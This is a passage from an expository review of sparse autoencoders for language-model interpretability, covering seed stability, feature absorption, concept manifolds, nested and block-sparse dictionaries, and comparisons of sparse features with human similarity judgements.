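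None of these theorems guarantees that training will find the right dictionary. They cover any method that reproduces the data within the sparsity limit, but a training run can settle on a worse solution. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that, under an assumption about how the features overlap, the true features become a best solution for an SAE as they grow so rare that almost every input contains only one. SAEs for language models are far from this case, since they usually need dozens or hundreds of active features per token.

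Hillar and Sommer also describe what happens when a random compression scrambles patches of photographs before learning. Sparse coding then learns a dictionary that looks like noise, but its entries are active on the same patches, and to the same degree, as the edge-like entries that the method learns from the original photographs. A dictionary may therefore give the right code even if people can't interpret its entries.

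### Which conditions a language model meets

A language model's activity probably has enough dimensions, but it is less clear that the activity is a sum of a few fixed directions. SAEs leave part of it unexplained, and the circles that models use for numbers and weekdays need at least two dimensions each. Klindt and colleagues accept that features may be directions only approximately. Nobody knows how many features there are, or whether each appears in enough different combinations with others. Checking the spark condition for a dictionary of realistic size would take far too long, because the condition covers every possible combination of entries.

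Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replace that last condition with a measurable one. They require only that the entries active on real inputs be distinct enough from one another. If they are, their combinations vary enough, and the reconstruction error is small, then two SAEs trained on the same data must have nearly the same dictionary and codes.

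They also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders sharing the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different entries, as in the pentagon with two active features.

In practice, SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds can activate different features on the same token. Nelson and colleagues trained standard top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds and paired their features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The pairs averaged 0.81, but of the 40 features active on a given token in one run, only about 23 had their partner active in the other. When the researchers allowed features to take negative values, so that one feature could represent two opposite directions, this rose to about 31.

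The theory worked well on artificial data built to satisfy its assumptions. In the easier of two such tests, an SAE with a more powerful encoder activated almost exactly the same features in every run. On Pythia-160M, this encoder reconstructed the model's activity better than any other version, but its runs agreed with each other slightly less than those of the standard SAE. Nelson and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that the model's activity is not made of 40 features from a list of 4,096, in which case there may be no single correct answer.

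### Training again from another seed

The best-known test of seed dependence is *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activity in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They then paired the features of one SAE with those of another to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so chance matches are very unlikely.

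Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it. The result for larger dictionaries fits poorly with the expectation that scale makes learners converge.

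Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words. So a feature can have a clear label and still depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up a model's activity in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

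The kind of sparsity also matters. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty (the sum of activations described earlier) agreed more across seeds than top-k SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026) gives figures for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and calls a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. With the L1 penalty, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and about 10% for the top-k version with 64 features active at a time. But the L1 version explained 83% of the variance in the model's activity and the top-k version 89%, so the L1 version gained some of its extra stability by being less accurate.

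*Position* is more optimistic and reports a consistency of 0.80 for top-k SAEs. The two results are compatible because the 0.80 is an average similarity between paired features, while Paulo and Belrose's 30% is a share of features. If half of all pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but half the features would fail the 0.7 test.

#### Do the unstable features matter?

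The strongest reply to the seed results is that the features that change are the less important ones. For the June 2026 study, researchers trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and estimated that a feature reappears about 75% of the time on average. This is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's tests, but the June study's dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

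They then removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured the damage. Unstable features fire less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions.

Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable features contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. "Phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. The features that reappear are therefore more like the units people use when they talk about language.

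Unstable features from different runs mostly lay in the same part of the space, even though few individual directions matched. A test on artificial data shows how this can happen. The data combined 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well.

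On this account, two runs can find the same region of the model's activity and still divide it differently. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. In GPT-2, the shared region is large, with an effective size of about three-fifths of all the dimensions, so runs that find the same region could still divide it in many ways.

More training data helps only up to a point. In the June study, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, each against one trained on 500 million. The share of features that matched the larger run rose from 2% to 17% and then 29% in one top-k variant, and from 28% to 47% in an SAE with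 an L1 penalty.

Reconstruction was close to its final quality at 5 million tokens, long before most features had settled. In one pair with middling similarity, the small run's feature fired on medical words, while its partner in the large run fired on mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the two features have the same position in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values, so runs with different seeds might agree even less.

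### Looking for features that researchers planted

Two runs can agree and both be wrong, so researchers need data with known features to test whether SAEs find the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity target.

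In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. The standard top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three kinds of SAE recovered almost none (one found 3 of 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but they found mainly the most common features.

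The test is hard because $k \log(m/k)$ is 101 and the data have only 100 dimensions, which is near the limit of what compressed sensing allows even with a known dictionary. SAEs for real language models are usually further from this limit. But the top-k version's success on the simpler data shows that those data contained enough information to find the features, so the other methods were responsible for their failures there. Olshausen and Field's program had recovered the ingredients of its artificial images in 1996, but those tests were much smaller.

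These results also show that stability and correctness are different. Top-k SAEs trained on language models depend more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, but the top-k version was by far the best of those tested at recovering the planted features. Korznikov and colleagues did not test the L1 version on this data, so it might have done better or worse.

#### Random baselines

For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. In one, the encoder kept its random starting directions, and in another, the decoder did. In the third, the decoder directions could move, but their cosine similarity with their starting values had to stay at 0.8 or more.

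| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Decoder held near its random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The fully frozen versions did worse. They explained only about 60% of the variance, and editing with them was less precise, though some of their features still had clear descriptions. They did as well as they did partly because, with tens of thousands of features in the dictionary, some will track almost any concept by chance.

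The version in the table is less random than it sounds. Its encoder was free to learn, and a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 in some new direction. So although the comparison shows that good scores on these tests are poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, it does not show that training an SAE achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

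They also suspect that ordinary SAEs stay close to their random start, because the loss stops falling early in training. That would help explain why features depend on the seed. Suppose that two runs learn the same direction, but each ends up with 0.8 times its own random start plus 0.6 times the learned direction. The cosine similarity between the two results would be only 0.36, and Paulo and Belrose's test would count them as unrelated.

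### Untrained networks

In a more extreme test, reported in 2025, Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to language models with random weights and still got features with plausible automatic descriptions. Such a model has learned nothing, so any match between its features and human concepts comes from the data and the dictionary alone. The features probably reflect the text, because even a random network tends to respond to the same word in similar ways, and a feature that fires on one word is easy to describe.

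The June 2026 study repeated the experiment with an untrained GPT-2 and added a test of stability. Descriptions of the untrained model's features could still score well, but almost none of the features were stable, whereas the trained GPT-2 had a large group of stable features across a wide range of thresholds. This partly addresses the sanity checks by giving researchers a test that an untrained model fails, but the study did not measure the stability of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs.

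### Two algorithms and the same sounds

If the data had only one sparse description, different algorithms should find it, as should runs of the same algorithm with different seeds. Many algorithms learn edges from photographs, and Garfinkle and Hillar suggest that these edges may be "canonical" in some sense.

Dodds and DeWeese tested whether this holds for sound in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* (2019). They converted speech recordings into pictures of how much energy each frequency carries from moment to moment, and prepared photographs in the same way for comparison. They reduced both to 200 dimensions, then trained a conventional sparse coding algorithm and SAILnet, the model with spiking neurons, each with 2,000 dictionary entries.

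SAILnet and the conventional algorithm learned very similar dictionaries from photographs. From speech, the conventional algorithm learned several kinds of feature that SAILnet did not, including checkerboard patterns of frequency and time. Each algorithm gave nearly the same result from different random starts, so a researcher who used only one and changed only the seed would have found stable features and no sign that another sparse code existed.

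The difference seems to come from the sounds. Edges in photographs are all similarly sparse and appear as light on dark about as often as dark on light. Speech is more varied and less symmetrical. Voices often put energy into regularly spaced frequencies but almost never leave regularly spaced gaps in a broad noise, and sounds tend to start suddenly and fade slowly. SAILnet learned mostly features with one-sided patterns like these. The checkerboards are more symmetrical and only moderately sparse, so an algorithm can easily leave them out.

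Sparse coding therefore became known for its results on photographs, where the choice of algorithm makes little difference. Language-model activity may be more like speech, where the choice matters more. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on the same data with the same target sparsity, and one found nearly all the planted features while another found three.

### Stability and human concepts

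If a feature recurs across seeds, the random starting values did not create it. Nelson and colleagues call such agreement a "bare minimum", because two runs that find different mechanisms in a model cannot both have found the true one. But a stable feature can come from the algorithm, as the checkerboards do, or from recurring patterns in the training text.

A stable feature can be foreign to people, like the circles that models use for addition. To show that a feature matches a human concept, researchers have to compare it with what people do. A description written by another language model is a weak substitute for this comparison, since features from untrained networks can pass that test.

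An unstable feature does not show that the model lacks the concept. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. One SAE might divide the circle into weekdays and weekend, and another might give each day its own feature. The features would differ between the SAEs, but the circle would stay the same, and it would contain all the information needed to tell Tuesday from Saturday. Someone looking for the human concept in a single feature would miss it.

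*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability research, therefore recommends treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several and testing what each feature does. Researchers can remove a feature to see whether the concept disappears from the model's responses, or activate it alone to see whether the concept appears. A feature that passes both tests affects the model's behaviour as its label predicts, even if training with another seed would have divided that part of the model's activity differently.

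## Whether the cheapest sparse code follows human categories

Even if a sparse coding problem has only one correct solution, that solution could divide the world differently from the way people do. People put the same thing in many categories, so a giraffe is also a mammal, an animal and something tall. In a sparse code, each category with its own active feature adds to the sparsity penalty. The code with the lowest penalty that still reconstructs the input may therefore leave out categories that people use.

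### The giraffe and the animal

Suppose a language model represents "animal" and "giraffe" as perpendicular directions of length 1, $a$ and $g$. Every giraffe is an animal, so the model's activity is $a + g$ for a giraffe and $a$ for a kind of animal that has no direction of its own.

The dictionary most people would expect has one feature for each direction. On a giraffe, both are active at strength 1, and an L1 penalty charges 2. Now replace the giraffe feature with a merged one that points halfway between $a$ and $g$, again with length 1. At a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, it reconstructs the giraffe exactly and needs no help from the other feature:

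$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a+g}{\sqrt{2}} = a+g$$

The penalty is now about 1.41, and one feature is active instead of two. This requires the "animal" feature to stay inactive on giraffes. Encoder weights of $a - g$ do this, since the weighted sum is 1 for other animals and 0 for giraffes. A top-k autoencoder has no penalty to reduce, but merging frees one of its $k$ places for another feature.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs the general one. They proved that for any pair of this kind, absorption lowers the L1 penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect. They do not shorten the merged direction to length 1, so in their version the penalty falls further, from 2 to 1.

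They also produced absorption in a simulation. An SAE with four features had to find four perpendicular directions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rare directions appeared only alongside the common one, the feature for the common direction did not activate on those inputs. At these frequencies, merging the two directions into a feature of length 1 on those inputs cuts the average sparsity penalty for the pair only from 0.30 to 0.27, but the reconstruction is just as good, so the total loss still falls.

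Sparsity penalties have treated causes as independent since Olshausen and Field's experiment. Nested categories violate that assumption, and people nest their categories in almost every domain. Absorption is therefore most likely where a dictionary would have to follow human categories most closely. It requires no extra entries, since the dictionary has one feature for giraffes and one for animals with or without it.

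### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letter of a word, a category with clear membership. They tested existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect a property from a model's activity.

One SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature didn't activate on the word "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" in its various forms activated instead.

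The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. Removing only the part of it that lay outside the probe's direction had no significant effect, so the damage came from losing spelling information that the "short" feature had absorbed.

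Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained themselves on two other models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, but no level of sparsity solved the problem. When few features were active per token, the letter features seldom fired wrongly but missed many words. Allowing more active features reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. No SAE's letter features did as well as the probes.

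The probes show that the model represents "starts with S" even for words the SAE feature misses, so the mismatch with the human category comes from the dictionary. A person reading the feature's strongest examples would see only words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect that it misses others. First letters may be an unusually bad case, because each covers a great many words. However, the team counted absorption only when one feature took over completely, so their rates are probably too low.

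### Larger dictionaries and narrower features

As a dictionary grows, narrower features tend to replace broad ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, including one for digits. Splitting can be harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a capital L and a small l, which can be combined to recover the whole category. Absorption is worse because the feature still appears to cover a whole category but doesn't activate for some of its members.

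If features only became finer as the autoencoder grew, they might at some size reach the basic units of the model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, they fitted eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features to GPT-2 and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the feature repeats something already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 were new, with no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity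 of only about 0.3.

Other features in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary features at once and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination and activate only that one. The saving is the same as in the giraffe example, but colour and shape occur independently, so merging them takes more features. With 20 colours and 50 shapes, it takes 1,000 features instead of 70. A larger dictionary can therefore make its code sparser by replacing general features with combinations.

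The team fitted a second SAE to the 49,152 decoder directions of the first to test whether its features were combinations of simpler ones. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

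The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what makes each feature distinct. It also has its own sparsity constraint and may have the same faults as the dictionary it decomposes. A feature can be a combination of parts and still match a human concept. Most people have a concept of Einstein, for example, and would not replace it with "famous German scientist".

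Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no dictionaries with millions of features, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. People also move between levels, calling the same animal a spaniel, a dog or a pet depending on the occasion, whereas sparse coding penalizes each level that is kept active.

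### Concepts that lie on curves

Some human concepts vary by degree, like temperature, or repeat in a cycle, like the days of the week. If a model represents similar values with similar activity, its activity follows a smooth path as the value gradually changes. For weekdays this path closes into a loop, as it does for some number representations in language models. Researchers call such a path, or a curved surface with more dimensions, a manifold.

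*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) examined the shapes that several concepts form in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Weekdays lay on a loop, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as another dimension. The model also uses these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved its activity from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly.

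A sparsity penalty favours cutting such a curve into pieces. SAE feature activations cannot be negative, but four features pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1, with at most two active at a time. At the point halfway between right and up, two features are active at about 0.71 each, so the L1 penalty is about 1.41. A fifth feature pointing straight at that point would reduce the penalty to 1. If the dictionary has spare entries, giving each stretch of the circle its own feature therefore lowers the penalty.

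Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways that features can represent a curve. In *capture*, the same small group of features represents the whole curve, and how strongly each feature activates shows where on the curve an input lies. In *shattering*, separate features cover separate stretches. In *dilution*, many overlapping features cover the curve redundantly. The team first trained top-k SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture was best with about four active features per input and got worse with fewer or more.

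None of the five types of SAE tested in Llama captured the curves with a small group of features. All five reconstructed the activity well, but they spread each curve over many more features than it had dimensions. On the weekday loop, individual features responded to particular days. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

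Some of these pieces are familiar to people, who also divide the week into named days and read a year as a decade and a digit. But a list of day features does not include the fact that Tuesday is next to Wednesday, which anyone who knows the days also knows. Temperature has no obvious places to divide it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom in where to divide may be one reason features depend on the seed.

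The shape is still present in the code as a whole, and researchers can try to recover it by grouping features. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that tend to fire together or to exclude each other. Comparing the features' directions does not work well, because features for opposite sides of a loop point in different directions. Their method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of measurement error in scientific text. They regard it as a workaround, since features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

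### The geometry each autoencoder assumes

Different types of SAE divide the same activity differently. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used the region of activity where a feature fires to work out which shapes each type can isolate.

A ReLU feature fires wherever its weighted sum is above zero, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). A single feature can therefore match a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. The same holds for JumpReLU, a variant in which each feature has its own learned threshold.

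A top-k feature fires only if its score is among the $k$ highest. Ignoring the added constants, doubling the activity doubles every score and preserves their ranking. Which features fire therefore depends only on the activity's direction, so concepts must differ in direction to activate different features. A top-k SAE also uses the same number of features for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. However, days of the week arranged in a loop need two dimensions, while a simple property such as whether a word is capitalised may need only one.

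Suppose a model stored loudness as strength along a single direction, with quiet at 1, medium at 2 and loud at 3. A ReLU feature that fires on medium sounds must also fire on either quiet or loud ones, because it fires on every value to one side of a threshold. A top-k SAE would activate the same features for all three. Neither type can have a feature that fires only on medium sounds, although people easily use "medium" as a category.

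Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE that allows curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions. In their tests, it found concepts that the other types missed. They argue that no type of SAE is best for every model, and that switching types can reveal some concepts and hide others. Failing to find a human concept with one type of SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

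### Nested dictionaries

One remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries of features inside larger ones. The smallest contains only the first few features. Each dictionary is trained to reconstruct the input using only its own features.

Suppose the small dictionary contains the "animal" feature and only the large one contains the giraffe feature. On a giraffe, the small dictionary can reconstruct $a$ but not $g$, for a squared error of 1. If absorption keeps "animal" from activating, the error rises to 2. Absorption would still reduce the L1 penalty by $0.59\lambda$, so if both reconstructions count equally, it now lowers the loss only when $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

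*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) confirmed this on artificial data with parent and child categories. An ordinary SAE's parent feature turned off when a child was active, but the parent feature of a nested SAE with the same total number of features did not. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had much less absorption, splitting and merging than other types and reconstructed the model's activity about as well.

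Nesting doesn't guarantee that the same general features will return in another run or at another level of sparsity, and the extra reconstructions take more computation. The small dictionary learns whichever features reduce error most, so it may leave out a rare category that people care about. Nesting doesn't solve the problem of curves either, since a Matryoshka SAE was one of the five types that failed to capture them in Llama.

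### Sparsity over groups of features

Block sparsity is better suited to curves. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into small blocks of features and limit the number of active blocks. Within an active block, every feature can take any value, including a negative one. Two features are enough to store the week as a circle:

$$(z_1, z_2) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$$

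The length of this pair is 1 for every day, so the block is equally active for all seven. The length shows whether the input is about a day of the week, and the angle $\theta$ shows which day. In an ordinary SAE, the set of active features indicates both.

On artificial data made by adding up known shapes, three versions of this method recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a top-k SAE. The gap is not surprising, because the researchers built these data to fit the assumption behind blocks. The tests on trained vision models are more informative. In the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, each neuron or SAE feature responds to curved lines at a narrow range of angles, while a single block covered all the angles and arranged them in a loop.

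In the newer vision model DINOv3, the average block used only two to four dimensions, even when allowed 16. Blocks also gave a shorter description of the model's activity, partly because naming a block takes less information than naming each feature in it. For example, specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 separate features are active takes about 239.

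Fel and colleagues also looked for the single block that best detected each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Blocks did better than ordinary SAE features at every sparsity level they tested. Some of the gain may come from a block having several directions, while an SAE feature has only one. Still, the match with these human-chosen categories improved when the researchers relaxed sparsity within each concept and kept it between concepts.

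### Telling the dictionary which concepts to find

The most direct remedy is to train the dictionary with human labels. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 1,000 invented biographies and asked it about six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They first trained an SAE without labels. They then reserved one feature, or slot, for each relation and trained the SAE further to activate the right slot for each question. Another 10,000 features were free to reconstruct everything else.

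The effective number of features measures how widely a relation was spread. It is 4 if four features share the activity equally, and close to 1 if a single feature has nearly all of it. Each relation was spread over hundreds to thousands of features without labels, but the number fell to about one with labels.

The comparison favors the supervised SAE because Yang and colleagues' formula for this number covers only the reserved slots. The supervised SAE therefore could not have scored above six, while the figures for the unsupervised SAE must cover far more features. A relation could have a clean slot and still be partly encoded in the free features, although the training includes a term that discourages this.

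Better evidence comes from questions with unfamiliar wording and from changing the model's answers. In the best-performing middle layer, the right slot was the most active one for 91% of questions whose wording the SAE had not seen. The researchers also asked about one relation while adding the direction of another relation's slot to the model's activity. In 85% of these trials, GPT-2 gave the correct answer for the added relation, such as the person's university when asked for their birth date.

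On questions that chained two relations, such as the classmate of someone's mentor, the slots still identified each relation perfectly, but at most 8% of such swaps worked. So a feature can match a human category exactly and still give little control over how the model uses it.

### Whether the gains come from sparsity

In AlignSAE, the sparsity penalty applies to the free features but not to the six slots. When Yang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the training term that ties slots to labels, the slots identified the relation 17% of the time, which is chance for six options, so the match came from the labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one arrangement comes from their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the relations.

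The advantage of nested and block-sparse dictionaries also comes from their structure, since the ordinary SAEs they outperform are sparse too. Nested dictionaries add the assumption that general concepts should work without specific ones, and block-sparse dictionaries add the assumption that a concept can vary along several dimensions. People's categories have both properties, but limiting the number of active features does not by itself produce them.

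Sparsity still helps somewhat. In the four-direction simulation, an ordinary SAE without extra structure recovered directions that occurred independently, and the sparsity penalty also helped in Cunningham and colleagues' editing test. An ordinary sparse code works well for concepts that are rare, unrelated and either present or absent, but has problems when concepts contain one another or blend into one another.

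If sparsity alone produced human concepts, making a dictionary sparser should steadily improve its match to them. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) tested this on vision models in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. They varied how many SAE features could be active and compared the features with directions that other networks had learned from human labels.

With more active features, the SAE's activity predicted the human-labelled concepts better, but its individual features aligned less closely with the human-labelled directions. The better prediction is partly expected, because a denser code keeps more information. Rocchi and colleagues found the best compromise at intermediate sparsity. They treat the human labels as only a partial reference, since a feature that matches no label may still correspond to something people recognise but nobody labelled.

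## How sparse machine features compare with human judgements and brain responses

Labels like the ones Rocchi and colleagues used capture only a small part of human concepts. They show which category someone put a picture in, but not that people find a wolf more like a dog than like a sheep. Psychologists study this finer structure by asking people to judge similarity, and researchers can ask a machine the same questions. They can also compare a model's features directly with brain activity.

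### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, and so chooses the most similar pair. The third picture provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third picture is a table, because both are food. If the other two pictures are a lipstick and a rock, they might pair it with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because you can throw both. Over many triplets, the choices reveal which properties people use, without anyone having to name them.

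Zheng and colleagues collected 1.45 million usable choices about photographs of 1,854 objects, from aardvark to zucchini. That is only about 0.13% of the possible triplets, so they needed a model to predict the rest. They gave each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, one for each dimension and none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is

$$S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

and the probability that someone picks $i$ and $j$ as the most similar pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

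$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and red. A tomato scores (1, 1), milk (2, 0) and a lipstick (0, 1). The similarity is 2 for tomato and milk, 1 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The formula predicts that 67% of people will pick the lipstick as the odd one out, 24% the milk and 9% the tomato.

Nobody tells the program what the dimensions are. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make this quantity as small as possible:

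$$-\sum_{\text{triplets}} \log P(\text{chosen pair}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,f} x_{if}$$

The first term falls when the numbers make people's actual choices more likely. The second is the same kind of sparsity penalty that sparse autoencoders use, and it also pushes the values toward zero in any dimension that the choices don't support. Because the numbers can't be negative, one dimension can't cancel another, so each number can be read as the amount of some property.

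Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49, of which a typical object used 14. When they repeated the fit from other random starts, about 39 dimensions on average matched closely between any two runs. The fitted numbers predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. Guessing would get 33.3%, and no model could do better than about 67.3%, because people disagree with one another.

The human dimensions in these studies are sparse because the researchers made them sparse. That is a reasonable assumption, but it means the results cannot show whether human concepts are sparse. Zheng and colleagues picked the value of $\lambda$ that best predicted held-out choices, but they searched only between 0.007 and 0.010, so it remains unclear how much worse a dense description would have done.

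### People and an image-recognition network

Before the survey of 162 vision models, *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) used the task to compare people with a single network in detail. The network, VGG-16, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and is popular with neuroscientists. The human data were 4.7 million choices about the same 1,854 objects.

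A network can't follow instructions to pick the odd one out, so the researchers simulated its choices. For each of 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs, they compared the activity that the three photographs produced in the network's second-to-last layer and counted the one outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They then used the same program, a successor to Zheng and colleagues' method, to fit one sparse, non-negative embedding to the human choices and another to the network's. The human embedding had 68 dimensions and the network's had 70.

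Many of the network's dimensions seemed recognisable, with some grouping food or technology and others grouping round or green things. Across all pairs of objects, similarities from the human and network embeddings had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched single dimensions correlated at about 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the overall match, so the match doesn't depend on a few chance pairings.

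However, the human dimensions were mostly semantic (about what a thing is or what it is for), while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Two raters sorted the dimensions into these categories, or marked them unclear, without knowing which came from people. Mahner and colleagues found the same visual bias in four other networks, although it was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions.

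The bias also affected choices. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the probability of each choice changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual or mixed dimensions mattered most for the network. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same picture using different dimensions, so they can often agree on answers even when their concepts differ.

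Two dimensions can seem to represent the same concept and still have a correlation well below 1. People and VGG-16 both had a dimension that looked like "animal" from its top-scoring pictures. But the network's version gave very low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to cages, wire mesh and various natural objects. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, it fails at detection because it misses animals, and at separation because it includes cages. VGG-16's training pictures may have included many animals behind wire, although Mahner and colleagues don't test this explanation. A dimension for string also included things that were not string-like.

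The usual checks had not revealed these problems. Mahner and colleagues had made heat maps of the image regions that drove each dimension, generated pictures that maximised it, and edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black. All three methods largely supported the labels. The mismatch appeared only when the researchers looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. Most studies of SAE features don't make this comparison because there is no human version of the feature to compare with.

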